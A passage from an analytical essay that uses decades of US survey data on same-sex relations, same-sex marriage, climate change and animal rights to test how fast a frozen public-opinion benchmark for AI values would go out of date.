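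Designers who worried about picking an unusual year could average several years. This would have softened the swing in Gallup's question, on which the eight polls from 1977 to 1989 average 39% for legality. It would not have helped with the GSS question, on which the "always wrong" share averages 74% from 1973 to 1990. Averaging protects a benchmark from an unusual year but not from a later turning point. A freeze date can also fall on a high point of acceptance. Gallup (2026) reports that the share calling same-sex relations morally acceptable fell from 71% in 2022 to 64% in 2023 and has stayed near that level.

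### The trend before the turn

Scholars disagree about how much disapproval grew before 1991. Rosenfeld writes that Americans "steadily became more hostile", whereas Tom W. Smith (2011), in *Public Attitudes toward Homosexuality*, a report for NORC, sees "little change". In Smith's figures, the share answering "always wrong" rose from 66% in 1974 to 75% in 1987. But his totals include people who did not know or gave some other answer, and that group shrank from 8% to 3% over the same years. Among people who chose one of the four answers, the increase was small, between five and six points.

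Either description would have misled a forecaster. If disapproval had kept rising at its average pace from 1973 to 1990, it would have reached about 80% in 2022. Starting the trend in 1976, when disapproval was at its lowest for the period, gives about 90%. Both forecasts are further from the actual 29% than the 1990 figure is, so a benchmark that tried to anticipate moral change by extending recent trends would have done worse on this item than one frozen in 1990.

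A forecaster in 1993 who extrapolated the 11-point fall of the previous two years would have made the opposite mistake, predicting that the share answering "always wrong" would reach zero by about 2005. The share was 60% in 1996 and still 55% in 2006, and it began to fall quickly again only after that.

In 1990, the differences between generations were the one clue that disapproval might fall. Rosenfeld shows that people born earlier were more likely to answer "always wrong", so cohort replacement should have reduced disapproval. But the members of each generation were becoming less tolerant, and this outweighed it. Someone who had separated the two effects could have predicted that disapproval would fall if people stopped changing their minds. That forecast would still have missed how fast it fell, because cohort replacement is slow and was no reason to expect every generation to start becoming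 more tolerant.

### A question the GSS had not yet asked

The GSS first asked about same-sex marriage in 1988, when 11.6% of respondents agreed that "Homosexual couples should have the right to marry one another". In 2016, by Rosenfeld's figures, 59.2% did. A straight line fitted through all the surveys shows support growing by about 1.76 percentage points a year. The 1988 answer has an item score of 0.52 against 2016.

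A benchmark drawn from the GSS in 1985 would have contained no question about same-sex marriage. An AI system asked about it would have had to work out an answer from related questions, above all the one on same-sex relations. Answers to the two questions are closely linked. Rosenfeld reports that in 2006, legal same-sex marriage was supported by 13% of people who called same-sex relations "always wrong", 41% of those who answered "almost always wrong" and 84% of those who answered "not wrong at all".

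However, the link is not stable enough to fill the gap. Applying those three percentages to the 1985 answers gives support for same-sex marriage of at least 23%, about twice what the GSS found in 1988. Evidently, many people in 1988 who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations did not think gay couples should be able to marry. A system that filled in missing answers this way could therefore have been badly wrong, even if it had figures from two decades later.

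A benchmark set in 1990 would have had the 1988 answer on same-sex marriage, but the GSS did not repeat the question until 2004, when Smith's table shows 30% in agreement. Nobody could have checked the benchmark against new GSS data during those 16 years, which included the whole period in which opinion on homosexuality turned.

The question came back as a regular item with a mistake in its wording. *An Addendum about unintentional GSS wording changes* (Rosenfeld 2023) explains that the GSS accidentally dropped the word "should" from 2006 to 2018. Respondents in those years were asked whether they agreed that homosexual couples "have the right to marry one another". After the US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in *Obergefell v. Hodges* in June 2015, that was a true statement about the law, so an opponent of same-sex marriage could honestly agree with it. The survey's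 principal investigator noticed the mistake only in 2020.

The 59.2% for 2016 therefore breaks the rule that both readings must use the same wording. Using only the surveys with the original wording, Rosenfeld finds that support rose from 11.8% in 1988 to 67.5% in 2022, or 1.67 points a year, and the item score falls to 0.44. The missing word slightly exaggerated the pace of change, but support would have grown greatly with either wording.

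### Bill Clinton's campaign in 1992

Rosenfeld looks for causes specific to gay rights, because a general liberal shift would not explain why opinion changed so much faster here than on other subjects. He points to Bill Clinton's first presidential campaign because of its timing. Between the GSS surveys of 1991 and 1993, the share of respondents answering "always wrong" fell from 77.4% to 66.1%, whereas the average attitude in the survey moves by about a third of a point a year.

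Clinton promised during the campaign to end the ban on gay people serving in the military. In his televised speech accepting the Democratic nomination, he named gay people among the groups that others had wrongly set apart from the rest of the country. Rosenfeld argues that until then American political leaders had been uniformly hostile when they mentioned gay people at all. He draws on the political scientist John Zaller's view that leaders have the most influence on matters the public has no experience of. Many heterosexual Americans did not know anyone who was openly gay, so a change in what leaders said could have made a large difference.

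Around 1992, people in their twenties, people of about 40 and people of about 60 also all started to become less hostile. Ageing cannot explain this, since they were at different stages of life, and neither can cohort replacement, since the change took place within each generation. Something in those years must have affected adults of all ages.

That could have been Clinton's campaign or almost anything else that reached the whole country at the time. The GSS did not ask the question in 1992, so it cannot show whether opinion turned before or after he spoke. Gallup's question on legality suggests that part of the change came earlier. Support for legality had reached 48% in the first week of June 1992, 13 points higher than in 1988, and Clinton gave his acceptance speech in July. People may have become willing to leave same-sex relations legal before they stopped regarding them as wrong, but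 the Gallup result still makes it harder to credit the whole turn to one campaign.

Clinton's record in office also complicates this explanation. He signed "Don't Ask, Don't Tell", which required gay people in the military to hide their sexuality, and in 1996 the Defense of Marriage Act, which denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages. If people take their lead from politicians, these laws should have slowed the growth of acceptance. Growth did slow after 1996, but a single slowdown is consistent with many theories. Rosenfeld himself says that the coincidence of dates is suggestive but does not prove that the campaign caused the change.

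### Coming out

Gay people themselves may have done more to change opinion, by telling their friends and families. Rosenfeld uses *Newsweek* polls that asked people whether they had a gay or lesbian friend or acquaintance. The share who said yes rose from 22.6% in 1985 to 67.0% in 2008. The number of gay people cannot have tripled in that time, so almost all of the increase must come from gay people being more open about their sexuality.

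The AIDS epidemic was one reason for this openness. Gay men whose partners were dying often found they had no right to visit them in hospital or to inherit from them. They needed to organise and raise money, which they could not easily do in secret. The share of people answering "always wrong" rose from 74% in 1980 to 77% in 1988, so the epidemic did not make the public more tolerant straight away. If Rosenfeld is right, the epidemic set off a change in the 1980s that began to appear in the opinion data only in the 1990s.

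To test whether contact mattered, Rosenfeld combined the answers of 2,789 people from *Newsweek* polls between 1994 and 2008. He compared support for same-sex marriage among people who were alike in age, generation, region, party, education, race and sex. Those with a gay friend or acquaintance had about 2.1 times the odds of supporting it (a coefficient of 0.74 on the log-odds scale). If someone without such a friend had a 35% chance of supporting same-sex marriage, a similar person with one would have a 53% chance. Having a gay relative also predicted support, but having a gay co-worker made no clear difference once Rosenfeld took the other factors into account.

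Gay people choose whom to tell, so tolerance could produce contact instead of the other way round. An earlier study by Gregory Herek and Eric Glunt found that gay men were more likely to come out to people they expected to be supportive. Rosenfeld replies that if this fully explained the link between contact and support, the link should have disappeared once he controlled for predictors of support, but it only shrank, from 0.93 to 0.74.

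This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Two Southern Republicans of the same age and education can differ a great deal in how they talk about gay people. A gay friend would notice the difference, but the *Newsweek* data don't record it. Separating cause from effect would require interviewing the same people before and after a friend came out to them. The GSS didn't begin re-interviewing respondents until 2006, and the large surveys rarely asked about gay acquaintances in the decades that mattered. Rosenfeld accepts that polls taken at a single moment are poorly suited to showing causes.

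Even if contact caused the whole difference between 35% and 53%, its direct effect would account for only part of the change in support for same-sex marriage. The share of people with a gay friend grew by 44 points between 1985 and 2008. If each of these additional people became 18 points more likely to support same-sex marriage, overall support would have risen by about 8 points. It rose by about 27 points between 1988 and 2008, according to Rosenfeld's figures. Contact may also have worked indirectly, for example if people with gay friends persuaded others, but the *Newsweek* data cannot measure that.

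The timing is also hard to interpret. Half of Americans had a gay friend by about 1995, but half supported same-sex marriage only by about 2012. Rosenfeld suggests that contact changed people's views slowly. That is plausible, but any two rising trends can be made to match by shifting one of them by enough years. In 2008, 67% had a gay friend or acquaintance. In the January 2024 survey, only slightly more, 72%, said that a gay or lesbian friend, relative or co-worker had come out to them. Yet the share answering "always wrong" fell from about half in 2008 to under 30% in 2022. New acquaintances can hardly explain most of that fall, though long-standing ones may have continued to influence people.

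After Massachusetts's highest court ruled for same-sex marriage in 2003, opponents tried to reverse the decision by amending the state constitution, with support from the governor and the Catholic Church. Same-sex couples began to marry in 2004, and campaigners introduced them to legislators, some of whom had never spoken to an openly gay person. The amendment failed. Rosenfeld credits this contact with overcoming the opponents' superior resources, but opinion was also changing across the country during those years, and legislators may have followed their voters.

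### Changes of mind in both directions

Most of the change seems to have come from people changing their minds. Rosenfeld cites an estimate by the sociologist Dawn Baunach that cohort replacement produced less than half of it. Smith puts more emphasis on generations, and reports that in 2010, 26% of people under 30 answered "always wrong", compared with 63% of people aged 70 or over. These findings are compatible, since cohort replacement can be a major contributor and still account for less than half of the change.

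Smith's figures also show that older adults had changed their views. People aged 40 to 69 in 2010 had nearly all been adults in 1990, when 73% of the whole population answered "always wrong". In 2010, between 42% and 54% of them gave that answer, depending on age group. The comparison somewhat overstates how many changed their minds, because these people were younger adults in 1990 and were probably already less likely than average to answer "always wrong".

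Disapproval fell among both liberals and conservatives. Downey found that almost 60% of self-described liberals in the early 1970s thought homosexuality was always wrong, and that by 2018 the share of conservatives who thought so had fallen to about the same level. The proportions of people calling themselves liberal or conservative hardly changed in between. Downey suspects that people choose these labels by comparing themselves with what they think is average, so today's conservatives may include people whose views would once have counted as liberal.

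On interracial marriage, conversion had moved people towards approval. On homosexuality, the same generations grew more disapproving until about 1990 and less so afterwards. Cohort replacement is easier to predict than conversion, because the young people who will make up much of the public in 20 years can already be surveyed. A forecaster in 1990 could have used their views, but would have had to guess how everyone else's would change.

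### What experts expected

Specialists' predictions were no better than the trend lines. In the 2008 second edition of *The Hollow Hope*, the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argued that American courts would be unable to bring about social change on same-sex marriage. Rosenfeld also cites books by the legal historian Michael Klarman from 2013 and the historian John D'Emilio from 2014. He writes that many scholars thought same-sex marriage so unlikely in the near future that campaigning for it would probably do more harm than good. *Obergefell* came seven years after Rosenberg's second edition and a year after D'Emilio's book.

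Their pessimism was understandable. In 2008 same-sex marriage was legal in only two states, and its supporters had lost nearly three dozen state referendums in a row. The national groups opposing gay rights also had more than ten times the revenue of the leading groups supporting them in the early 1990s, and still had about three times as much in 2010.

Individual people were no easier to predict. President Reagan nominated Anthony Kennedy to the Supreme Court in 1987, after the Senate rejected the more conservative Robert Bork. Kennedy had ruled against the plaintiffs in every gay rights case he had heard, and the National Gay and Lesbian Task Force opposed his confirmation. He later wrote the majority opinion in four major victories for gay rights, including *Obergefell*, which the Court decided five to four.

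Three books are weak evidence of what experts in general expected, especially since Rosenfeld chose them to show how surprising the outcome was. Rosenberg was also arguing about what courts could achieve, not forecasting public opinion, and a majority of the public could have supported same-sex marriage for years without the Court agreeing. But if experts in 2008 did expect the public to remain opposed for long, they had less excuse than a forecaster in 1990 would have had. Support had grown from about 12% in 1988 to 39% in 2008, and at that pace it would have passed half around 2016. The AP-NORC Center's *Same-Sex Marriage and Gay Rights* reports that the GSS first found a majority in 2014, at 56%.

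## A benchmark set in 2005: same-sex marriage, climate and animals

In 2005, Gallup asked Americans three times whether the law should recognise "marriages between homosexuals" as valid, with the same rights as traditional marriages. The wording was the same each time, but support was 28% in March, 39% at the end of April and 37% in August. In May 2022, support was 71% (Gallup, 2026). A benchmark based on one of the 2005 polls would therefore have been 32 to 43 percentage points below 2022 support, depending on which poll its designers had chosen.

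| Poll in 2005 | Should be valid | Should not be valid | Came after other questions on gay rights | Item score against 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 March | 28% | 68% | No | 0.57 |
| 29 April–1 May | 39% | 56% | No | 0.68 |
| 22–25 August | 37% | 59% | Yes | 0.66 |

Support for same-sex marriage rose 43 points in 17 years if measured from the March poll, and 32 points if measured from the April poll. Opponents had a clear majority in all three polls, so the choice of poll would have mattered mainly for a system that gave minority views some weight, and for anyone using this one item to judge how fast a benchmark goes out of date.

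### Question order, chance and wording

The August poll asked about other gay rights before it asked about marriage, and the March and April polls did not. Gallup's *Tolerance for Gay Rights at High-Water Mark* (2007) notes that support for same-sex marriage is usually lower when those other questions are missing. People who have just said that gay people deserve equal job opportunities may find it harder to oppose their marrying. If so, August should have had the highest figure, but April's was two points higher. Question order also cannot explain the gap between March and April, since neither poll asked those questions first.

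Question order does affect the answers, however. Moore (2004), in *Revisiting Gay Marriage vs. Civil Unions*, describes a Gallup experiment from May 2004. Half the sample heard a question about marriage and then one about civil unions, which would give gay couples some of the legal rights of married ones. The other half heard the questions in reverse order. Support for marriage was 42% when asked first and 35% when asked second. Moore suggests that some people support marriage because they favour equality in general, and no longer feel the need to once they have endorsed civil unions. Support for civil unions rose from 49% when asked first to 56% when asked second. A similar Pew Research Center experiment in 2003 also found an effect on civil unions, but none on marriage.

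Pollsters can mistake an effect of question order for a change in opinion. Support for same-sex marriage was 33% in a March 2004 poll and 42% in a May poll, and Moore concluded that it had risen nine points in two months. But the May poll had asked about gay rights first, and Gallup later moved that poll to a separate series for that reason. In July 2004, without those questions, support was 32%.

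Chance can explain more of the gap between March and April, though probably not all of it. Only 443 people answered this version of the question in March, and 492 in April. Gallup's *Gay Rights Attitudes a Mixed Bag* gives a margin of error of 5 points for half-samples of about this size. The margin for the difference between two such polls is larger:

margin of the difference = √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7 points

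The actual difference was 11 points. If opinion had stayed the same, two polls picked in advance would differ by that much about once in 400 tries. But these two gave the lowest and joint highest figures of ten Gallup polls between 2000 and 2005 that did not ask about gay rights first, and the extremes of ten polls tend to lie further apart than a random pair. Even so, if all ten had a margin of error of 5 points, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 11 points between the extremes less than one time in ten. Some of the rise therefore probably reflected a real change in opinion, or something in the interviews that the published tables don't show.

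Pew Research Center (2006) also found a large swing, with support falling from 39% to 33% in the four months to July 2006. Designers who wanted a single figure for 2005 would have done better to combine several polls. The ten Gallup polls average 34%, as do the March and April polls combined. A benchmark set at 34% would score 0.63 against 2022.

The March results also depended heavily on which answers Gallup offered. Baptist Press, a Southern Baptist news service, reported that Gallup had split its 909 respondents in two and asked each half a different question. The 28% came from the half who could only accept or reject marriage, and The Washington Times (2005) reported it as a sign that opposition was at an all-time high. Gallup asked the other 466 people which arrangement the law should recognise for gay couples. Marriage was chosen by 20% and civil unions by 27%, so 47% wanted some legal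 recognition, slightly more than the 45% who chose neither.

A benchmark built on the first half would have shown the public opposing same-sex marriage by more than two to one, while one built on the second half would have shown it evenly divided over whether gay couples should have any legal status at all. Both would have been accurate records of the same three days. An AI system that learned only from the first would have had no evidence that many opponents of same-sex marriage would have accepted a compromise.

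Gallup had also changed its wording from "homosexuals" to "same-sex couples" by 2022, which complicates the comparison. Gallup's *Americans Still Oppose Gay Marriage* reports that when both wordings were tested in May 2006, support was 39% with "homosexuals" and 42% with "same-sex couples", a difference that chance could easily produce. In a May 2005 test, Gallup found that 54% would let "homosexuals" teach in elementary schools, but 64% would let "gays and lesbians" do so.

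Later research on these terms is mixed. *Gay Marriage Tends to be More Popular than Same-Sex Marriage* (Husser and Fernandez, 2016) combined nine experiments with registered voters in North Carolina and found 47% support for "gay marriage" and 42% for "same-sex marriage". But it also cites a review of 138 surveys that found no systematic difference between the usual terms. The change of wording may have added a few points to the 2022 figure, but it cannot account for most of a rise of more than 30 points. Of the three polls, August's is the fairest to compare with 2022, because Gallup asked about gay rights before marriage in both.

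Support for gay rights in the polls was at a low point in 2005. In May 2003, Gallup found that 60% of respondents thought gay sex between consenting adults should be legal. The share fell to 50% that July, after the Supreme Court struck down a Texas law against it, and Gallup suspects a backlash against the ruling. It was 49% in August 2005 and 59% in May 2007. A freeze in 2005 would have locked in this dip, which a freeze two years earlier or later could have missed.

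### Climate opinion on average

A benchmark set in 1960 would have contained nothing on climate change. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber, 2013) reports that few Americans had heard of global warming before the hot summer of 1988. Gallup first asked how much people worried about it in May 1989, so a benchmark set in 1990 could only just have included it. Many of the people surveyed would have known little about the subject. In 1992, 22% still said they did not understand it at all.

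The table below combines figures from Gallup (2025) and Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* A dash means Gallup did not ask the question that year.

| Year | Worry "a great deal" | Warming is due more to human activity | Its effects have already begun | It will seriously threaten my way of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 30% | – | – | – |
| 1997 | 24% | – | 48% | 25% |
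| 2001 | 33% | 61% | 54% | 31% |
| 2005 | – | – | 54% | – |
| 2006 | 36% | 58% | 58% | 35% |
| 2010 | 28% | 50% | 50% | 32% |
| 2017 | 45% | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| 2022 | 43% | 65% | 60% | 45% |
| 2026 | 44% | 64% | 61% | 45% |

Worry about climate change moved much less than opinion on same-sex marriage, and it moved in both directions. The share of Gallup respondents who worried a great deal was 40% in 2000, 26% in 2004, 41% in 2007, 25% in 2011 and 46% in 2020. Gallup dropped the phrase "greenhouse effect" from the question in 2009 and later added "climate change", but most of these swings took place while the wording stayed the same.

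On an item like this, a benchmark can match public opinion better as it ages. The answer from 2000 would score 0.85 against the 2011 answer and 0.97 against the 2022 answer. Someone who checked it in 2011 would have concluded that it was going out of date and might have replaced it with the 2011 answer, which would score only 0.82 against 2022. On interracial marriage, by contrast, the gap between the old answer and the current one grew with almost every poll.

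Gallup did not ask about worry in 2005, so designers would have had to use its figure from 2004 (26%) or 2006 (36%). The 2004 figure scores 0.83 against 2022, and the 2006 figure scores 0.93. The only item in the table that Gallup asked in 2005, on whether the effects have already begun, scores 0.94.

That item is hard to freeze because the meaning of some answers depends on when the question is asked. In 2005, 5% of Americans said that the effects of climate change would start within a few years, and another 10% said within their lifetime. Those who expected them within a few years would have had to change their answer by 2022 to stay consistent. A system that kept repeating "within a few years" would no longer have expressed what they believed in 2005.

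Gallup found in 2026 that 64% blamed human activity for warming. Two other polls that spring found lower figures. Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026) found 59%, and Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W189* (2026) found 48%. Both differ from Gallup's figure by more than Gallup's figure changed between 2001 and 2026. Gallup offered only two causes, while Pew also let people answer that there was no solid evidence of warming (12%) or that they were not sure (17%).

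If the Gallup and Pew questions were treated as one item, their answers would score 0.84 against each other, even though the surveys took place in the same month. Gallup's 2001 answer scores 0.97 against its 2026 answer, but its lowest and highest answers in between, 50% in 2010 and 68% in 2017, score 0.82 against each other. The choice of pollster could therefore matter about as much as the choice of year for belief about the cause of warming. A benchmark would show that most Americans accept the human cause if it used Gallup's question, but not if it used Pew's.

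### The widening gap between the parties

The national averages for 2001 and 2026 are close despite large shifts within the public. Gallup reports the share of each political group that attributed warming to human activity in both years, so we can score each group separately.

| Group | 2001 | 2026 | Item score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 61% | 64% | 0.97 |
| Democrats | 72% | 90% | 0.82 |
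| Independents | 59% | 65% | 0.94 |
| Republicans | 52% | 28% | 0.76 |

A benchmark that stored only the national figure would look almost perfect after 25 years, even though the gap between the two parties had grown from 20 points to 62. A reviewer who saw only the score would have had no reason to investigate. Egan and Mullin (2017), in *Climate Change*, describe the same pattern in the research literature, where little meaningful long-term change in the public as a whole masks polarization between parties and ideologies.

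Guber reports that in 1998 nearly equal shares of Democrats (46%) and Republicans (47%) told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 the figures were 76% and 41%, and in 2026 they were 82% and 28%. Gallup says the parties began to diverge on environmental issues in the late 1990s, and thinks voters were probably following party leaders and commentators. In 1997 countries agreed on the Kyoto Protocol to cut emissions, and conservative commentators began to attack the evidence for warming and the proposals for dealing with it.

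Some of the divergence may come from people changing parties rather than changing their minds. Resources for the Future's *Partisan Views* (2024), a report on surveys going back to 1997, notes that fewer Americans now call themselves Republicans and more call themselves independents. If Republicans who accepted that humans cause warming were the most likely to leave, the share of Republicans who accept this would have fallen even if no one changed their mind. Polls that survey different people each time cannot show how often this happened.

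Guber also used Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 to compare people by how well they said they understood global warming. Democrats and Republicans differed in their concern only once they were somewhat familiar with the issue and with what their leaders said about it. The people who felt best informed were the most divided, whereas even most smokers had come to accept the evidence on smoking. This division is a difficulty for the proposal in *Chain of Alignment* to fix the public's values and let experts update the facts.

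*Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) reports that almost all climate scientists attribute the warming mostly to human activity. But trust in these scientists has also become partisan. In 2024, according to Resources for the Future, 88% of Democrats trusted climate scientists at least a moderate amount, compared with 43% of Republicans. A system that took its facts from climate scientists would have given accurate answers, but not by a method the whole public had agreed to.

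Designers could have stored each party's answers separately, as OpinionQA does for 60 groups. A Republican using a system with such a benchmark from 2001 would have read in 2026 that most Republicans accept that humans are causing global warming. This would have been a badly outdated description of Republicans, though closer to the science than what most Republicans now believe.

### Worry, belief and policy

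A person can accept that humans cause warming without worrying about it, and can favour action without doing either. The Pew survey of March 2026 allows this to be measured because it asked the same people about the cause of warming and about policy. Kennedy and Pula report that only 21% of Republicans said that warming was mostly due to human activity, while 54% supported US participation in international efforts to reduce its effects. At least 33% must therefore have supported those efforts while giving some other answer about the cause. A system inferring Republicans' policy views only from their beliefs about the cause would have been wrong for a third of them.

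Support for particular policies varies just as much. In 2024, Resources for the Future found that 61% of Republicans and 90% of Democrats wanted the government to reduce emissions from power plants. The figures for higher gasoline taxes were 6% and 50%. Whether climate policy appears to have majority support in both parties or in neither therefore depends on which policy a survey asks about.

Among all adults, support for international efforts has barely changed since Pew began asking, from 75% in January 2022 to 73% in March 2026. The share saying the federal government does too little about climate change has moved somewhat more, falling from 67% in 2018 to 56% in 2023 and then rising to 60% in 2026. But this question refers to what the government is doing at the time. Most of the recent rise came from Democrats, 80% of whom said "too little" under President Biden in 2023 and 87% under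 President Trump in 2026. They may have wanted the same policies in both years. Frozen answers to such a question would be as hard to apply later as the 1964 demand for smoking in fewer places "than it is now".

### Opinion on animals

Opinion on animals around 2005 is harder to follow because pollsters asked about it less often. In May 2003, Gallup (2003) found that 25% of Americans thought animals deserved "the exact same rights as people to be free from harm and exploitation". Another 71% thought animals deserved some protection but could still be used for people's benefit, and 3% thought they needed little protection. Gallup (2015) reported that the share choosing equal rights was again 25% in 2008 and rose to 32% in 2015. A benchmark set in 2005 would presumably have fixed this share at 25%, which scores 0.93 against the 2015 figure.

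This may or may not have been a trend. The wording stayed the same, but only half the sample, 497 people, answered the question in 2015. If about 1,000 people answered in 2008, as is usual in Gallup's polls, chance alone would rarely produce a seven-point difference, but it could account for several of those points. Two of the three readings were equal, so the higher one could also have come from a single unusual poll.

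Gallup's questions on the moral acceptability of using animals provide even less evidence for this period. Gallup (2006) found that 62% considered it morally acceptable to buy and wear fur and 61% accepted medical testing on animals. A year later the figures were 58% and 59%, but chance could explain declines of this size, and they cover only one year. These answers cannot be combined with those on animal rights to make a longer series, because the questions measure different things.

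In 2007, 37% of Americans called medical testing on animals morally wrong, but in 2008 only 25% said animals should have the same rights as people. Unless opinion changed sharply in between, at least 12% of adults objected to medical testing without believing in equal rights. A system that predicted views on testing from answers about rights would have missed them. In 2007, 59% also called cloning animals wrong, though many of them may have been thinking of the technology's dangers or of human cloning rather than of the animals.

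It is also unclear what people meant by equal rights. Vegetarians are a small minority in the United States, so most of the 32% who wanted animals to be as free from harm and exploitation as people must have eaten meat. Some may have sincerely held the view without living by it. Others may have been thinking of cruelty to pets, and might have answered differently if Gallup had mentioned slaughter.

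Designers could try to avoid this by recording what people do instead of what they say. A benchmark based on food purchases in 2005 would have shown almost no objection to killing animals for meat. But people often act for mixed reasons, which a record of behaviour leaves out. In the Pew survey of 2026, 95% of adults said they regularly turn off unused lights at home. Among those who do, 78% gave saving money as a major reason and 33% gave helping the environment. A benchmark of purchases would record the same preference whether someone bought the cheapest eggs because they didn't care about hens, because they couldn't afford others, or because they assumed that the law already protected the birds.

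### Questions nobody had asked

When a benchmark has no question on a subject, its users must infer an answer from related ones, as with same-sex marriage before 1988. Climate opinion offers another test of this method. Suppose designers in 1990 had left out global warming and used the answer on air pollution instead, since burning fuel causes both. That year 58% of Americans worried a great deal about air pollution but only 30% worried as much about global warming, so the substitute would have overstated concern about global warming by 28 points.

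By 2022, the two problems had become much more alike in the public's mind, with 45% worrying a great deal about air pollution and 43% about global warming, so the same substitution would have been almost perfect. Designers who tested the method on 2022 data would have thought it reliable and would not have learned that it had failed when the subject was new, which is when a system would most often need it.

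A more ambitious method is to reason from general values. Most people in 1960 presumably cared what happened to their grandchildren, and a system that knew the later science could have concluded that they would want to cut emissions. But they also wanted cars, heating and rising incomes, so it could instead have concluded that they would want to keep burning coal and oil. The system could not determine from the record of 1960 which consideration should prevail when they conflict.

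Later surveys did cover such conflicts, but only in general terms. According to Guber, Gallup has asked people since 1984 whether to give priority to protecting the environment, even at the risk of curbing economic growth, or to growth, even if the environment suffers to some extent. The answers show which goal people put first, but not how much growth they would give up to avoid a given amount of warming, so any figure the system used for that would come from its makers.

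The same is true of farm animals. Gallup found in 2003 that a clear majority of Americans favoured strict laws on how farmers treat animals. If asked years later about a legal ban on cages for hens, a system with that answer could reasonably support it, because cages confine the birds so closely. It could also oppose the ban, because 71% of the same public thought it appropriate to use animals for human benefit, and cages make eggs cheaper. People in 2003 might have had a definite opinion about cages if someone had asked them.

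Designers could instead let the system decline to answer when its benchmark has no matching question. This is honest, but more gaps would appear over time, and people would get the least help with the newest problems. Designers could also ask the public about each new subject as it arises and add the answers to the benchmark, but those answers would not predate the influence of AI. Asking new questions is the only option for some subjects, including AI itself, on which there were few earlier answers to freeze.

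### Those whom surveys leave out

Opinion polls usually interview only adults. None of the 18-to-34-year-olds in Gallup's May 2026 poll was older than 14 in 2005, so that year's polls on same-sex marriage would not have included them. In 2026, 78% of them supported it, compared with 52% of people aged 55 and over. A benchmark frozen in 2005 would have applied to them throughout their adult lives without including any of their answers. This exclusion would matter little if later surveys could update the benchmark, but a freeze prevents that.

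A benchmark of American opinion contains no answers from most of the groups that Americans expect global warming to harm most. In the 2026 survey by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, Americans most often expected at least a moderate amount of harm to future generations and to plant and animal species (68% each), followed by the world's poor (64%) and people in developing countries (62%). Only 45% expected that much harm to themselves.

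Respondents often speak up for others. Nearly three-quarters of Americans support international efforts on climate change, and in 2003, 96% thought animals deserved at least some protection. But respondents also decide how much of their own money and convenience to give up. The low support for gasoline taxes may partly reflect this, since drivers would pay them directly, though people may also doubt that such taxes work or think them unfair to the poor.

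A benchmark on interracial marriage could in principle have given more weight to the black Americans whom the laws affected, if pollsters had recorded their views separately. Children and people not yet born will be able to answer surveys when they grow up, but animals never will, so no reweighting of the answers could include animals' views of how people treat them.

A defender of a freeze could add a rule that the system must consider animals' interests whatever the survey says. Evidence about pain and distress could then partly replace the survey answers that animals can't give. But the designers would have to choose how much weight to give those interests, and a weight high enough to rule out most farming would contradict the view of the 71% of Americans who in 2003 thought it appropriate to use animals. If the designers followed the survey instead, the treatment of animals would depend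 entirely on what people believed in the year of the freeze.

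## How often opinion moves this far, and when it moves the other way

A defender of a freeze could object that interracial marriage, smoking and same-sex marriage are an unfair test. These examples are famous because opinion on them moved so far, and few people write about questions that the public has answered in much the same way for forty years. A fairer test would take every question that pollsters have repeated and measure how far opinion moved on the typical one.

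### The typical change

Rosenfeld ran such a test to find out how unusual the change on same-sex marriage was. He took all 483 attitude questions that the GSS had asked at least three times over at least ten years between 1972 and 2016, excluding questions about behaviour, health and circumstances. He reduced each question to two answers, such as approving and not approving, and measured the difference between the first reading and the last, which were 25 years apart on average. He repeated the calculation for 187 questions, spanning more than 32 years on average, from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a series of surveys of US citizens of voting age.

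Half of the GSS questions moved by less than 5.5 points. With two answers, the score follows directly:

item score of the median question = 1 − 0.054 ≈ 0.95

The table ranks the questions from the smallest change to the largest.

| Place in the ranking | Change in GSS (points) | Item score | Change in ANES (points) | Item score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5.4 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.91 |
| 75th percentile | 11.4 | 0.89 | 18.7 | 0.81 |
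| 90th percentile | 20.0 | 0.80 | 27.6 | 0.72 |
| 95th percentile | 25.4 | 0.75 | 34.9 | 0.65 |
| 99th percentile | 39.1 | 0.61 | 49.6 | 0.50 |
| Same-sex marriage, 1988–2016 | 47.6 | 0.52 | – | – |

The objection is right about same-sex marriage, which moved further than any other GSS question in the study. It was also among the fastest, since 95% of the questions moved by less than 0.97 points a year, little more than half its pace. It ranks first partly because of how Rosenfeld counted neutral answers. If he had dropped them, the questions about a relative marrying a black, Hispanic or Asian person, which are also famous cases, would have ranked above it.

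The ANES questions moved further, partly because they covered more years and partly because the questionnaire changed. From 1986, for example, the ANES asked about "the women's movement" instead of "the women's liberation movement", and in 2008 it reversed the order of the answers to a question on trust in the media. The GSS figures are therefore the better guide to how fast opinion itself moves.

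Older polls show similar stability. In *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, Page and Shapiro (1988) collected 1,128 repeated questions about government policy from surveys between 1935 and the late 1980s. On 58% of them, opinion never changed by as much as six points, the smallest change they counted as more than sampling error. The other questions produced 556 significant changes, of which 44% were smaller than ten points and only 13% were as large as 20 or 30 points. Those largest changes usually took many years. Their 1992 book, which continued the record to 1990, also described public opinion as fundamentally stable.

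However, Page and Shapiro included questions that pollsters had repeated after only weeks or months. Opinion has little time to move in a month, so their 58% is weak evidence about a benchmark meant to last for decades. Rosenfeld's study is more relevant because it has a ten-year minimum, and slightly more than half of its GSS questions also moved by less than six points.

The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* (2024) compared answers to repeated survey questions in several countries and found that answers to most questions changed little, most clearly in Mexico and South Africa.

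Even a study of all repeated questions does not cover a random sample of people's values, because survey designers choose which questions to repeat. Hout (2020), in *A New Compendium of Trends in the General Social Survey, 1972–2018*, notes that between a fifth and a third of the questions in every GSS appear in that year only. The survey's designers have also dropped some questions that the public had come to agree on, including several about race. Dropping these would make typical opinion look less stable than it is.

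### A few large errors in a good average

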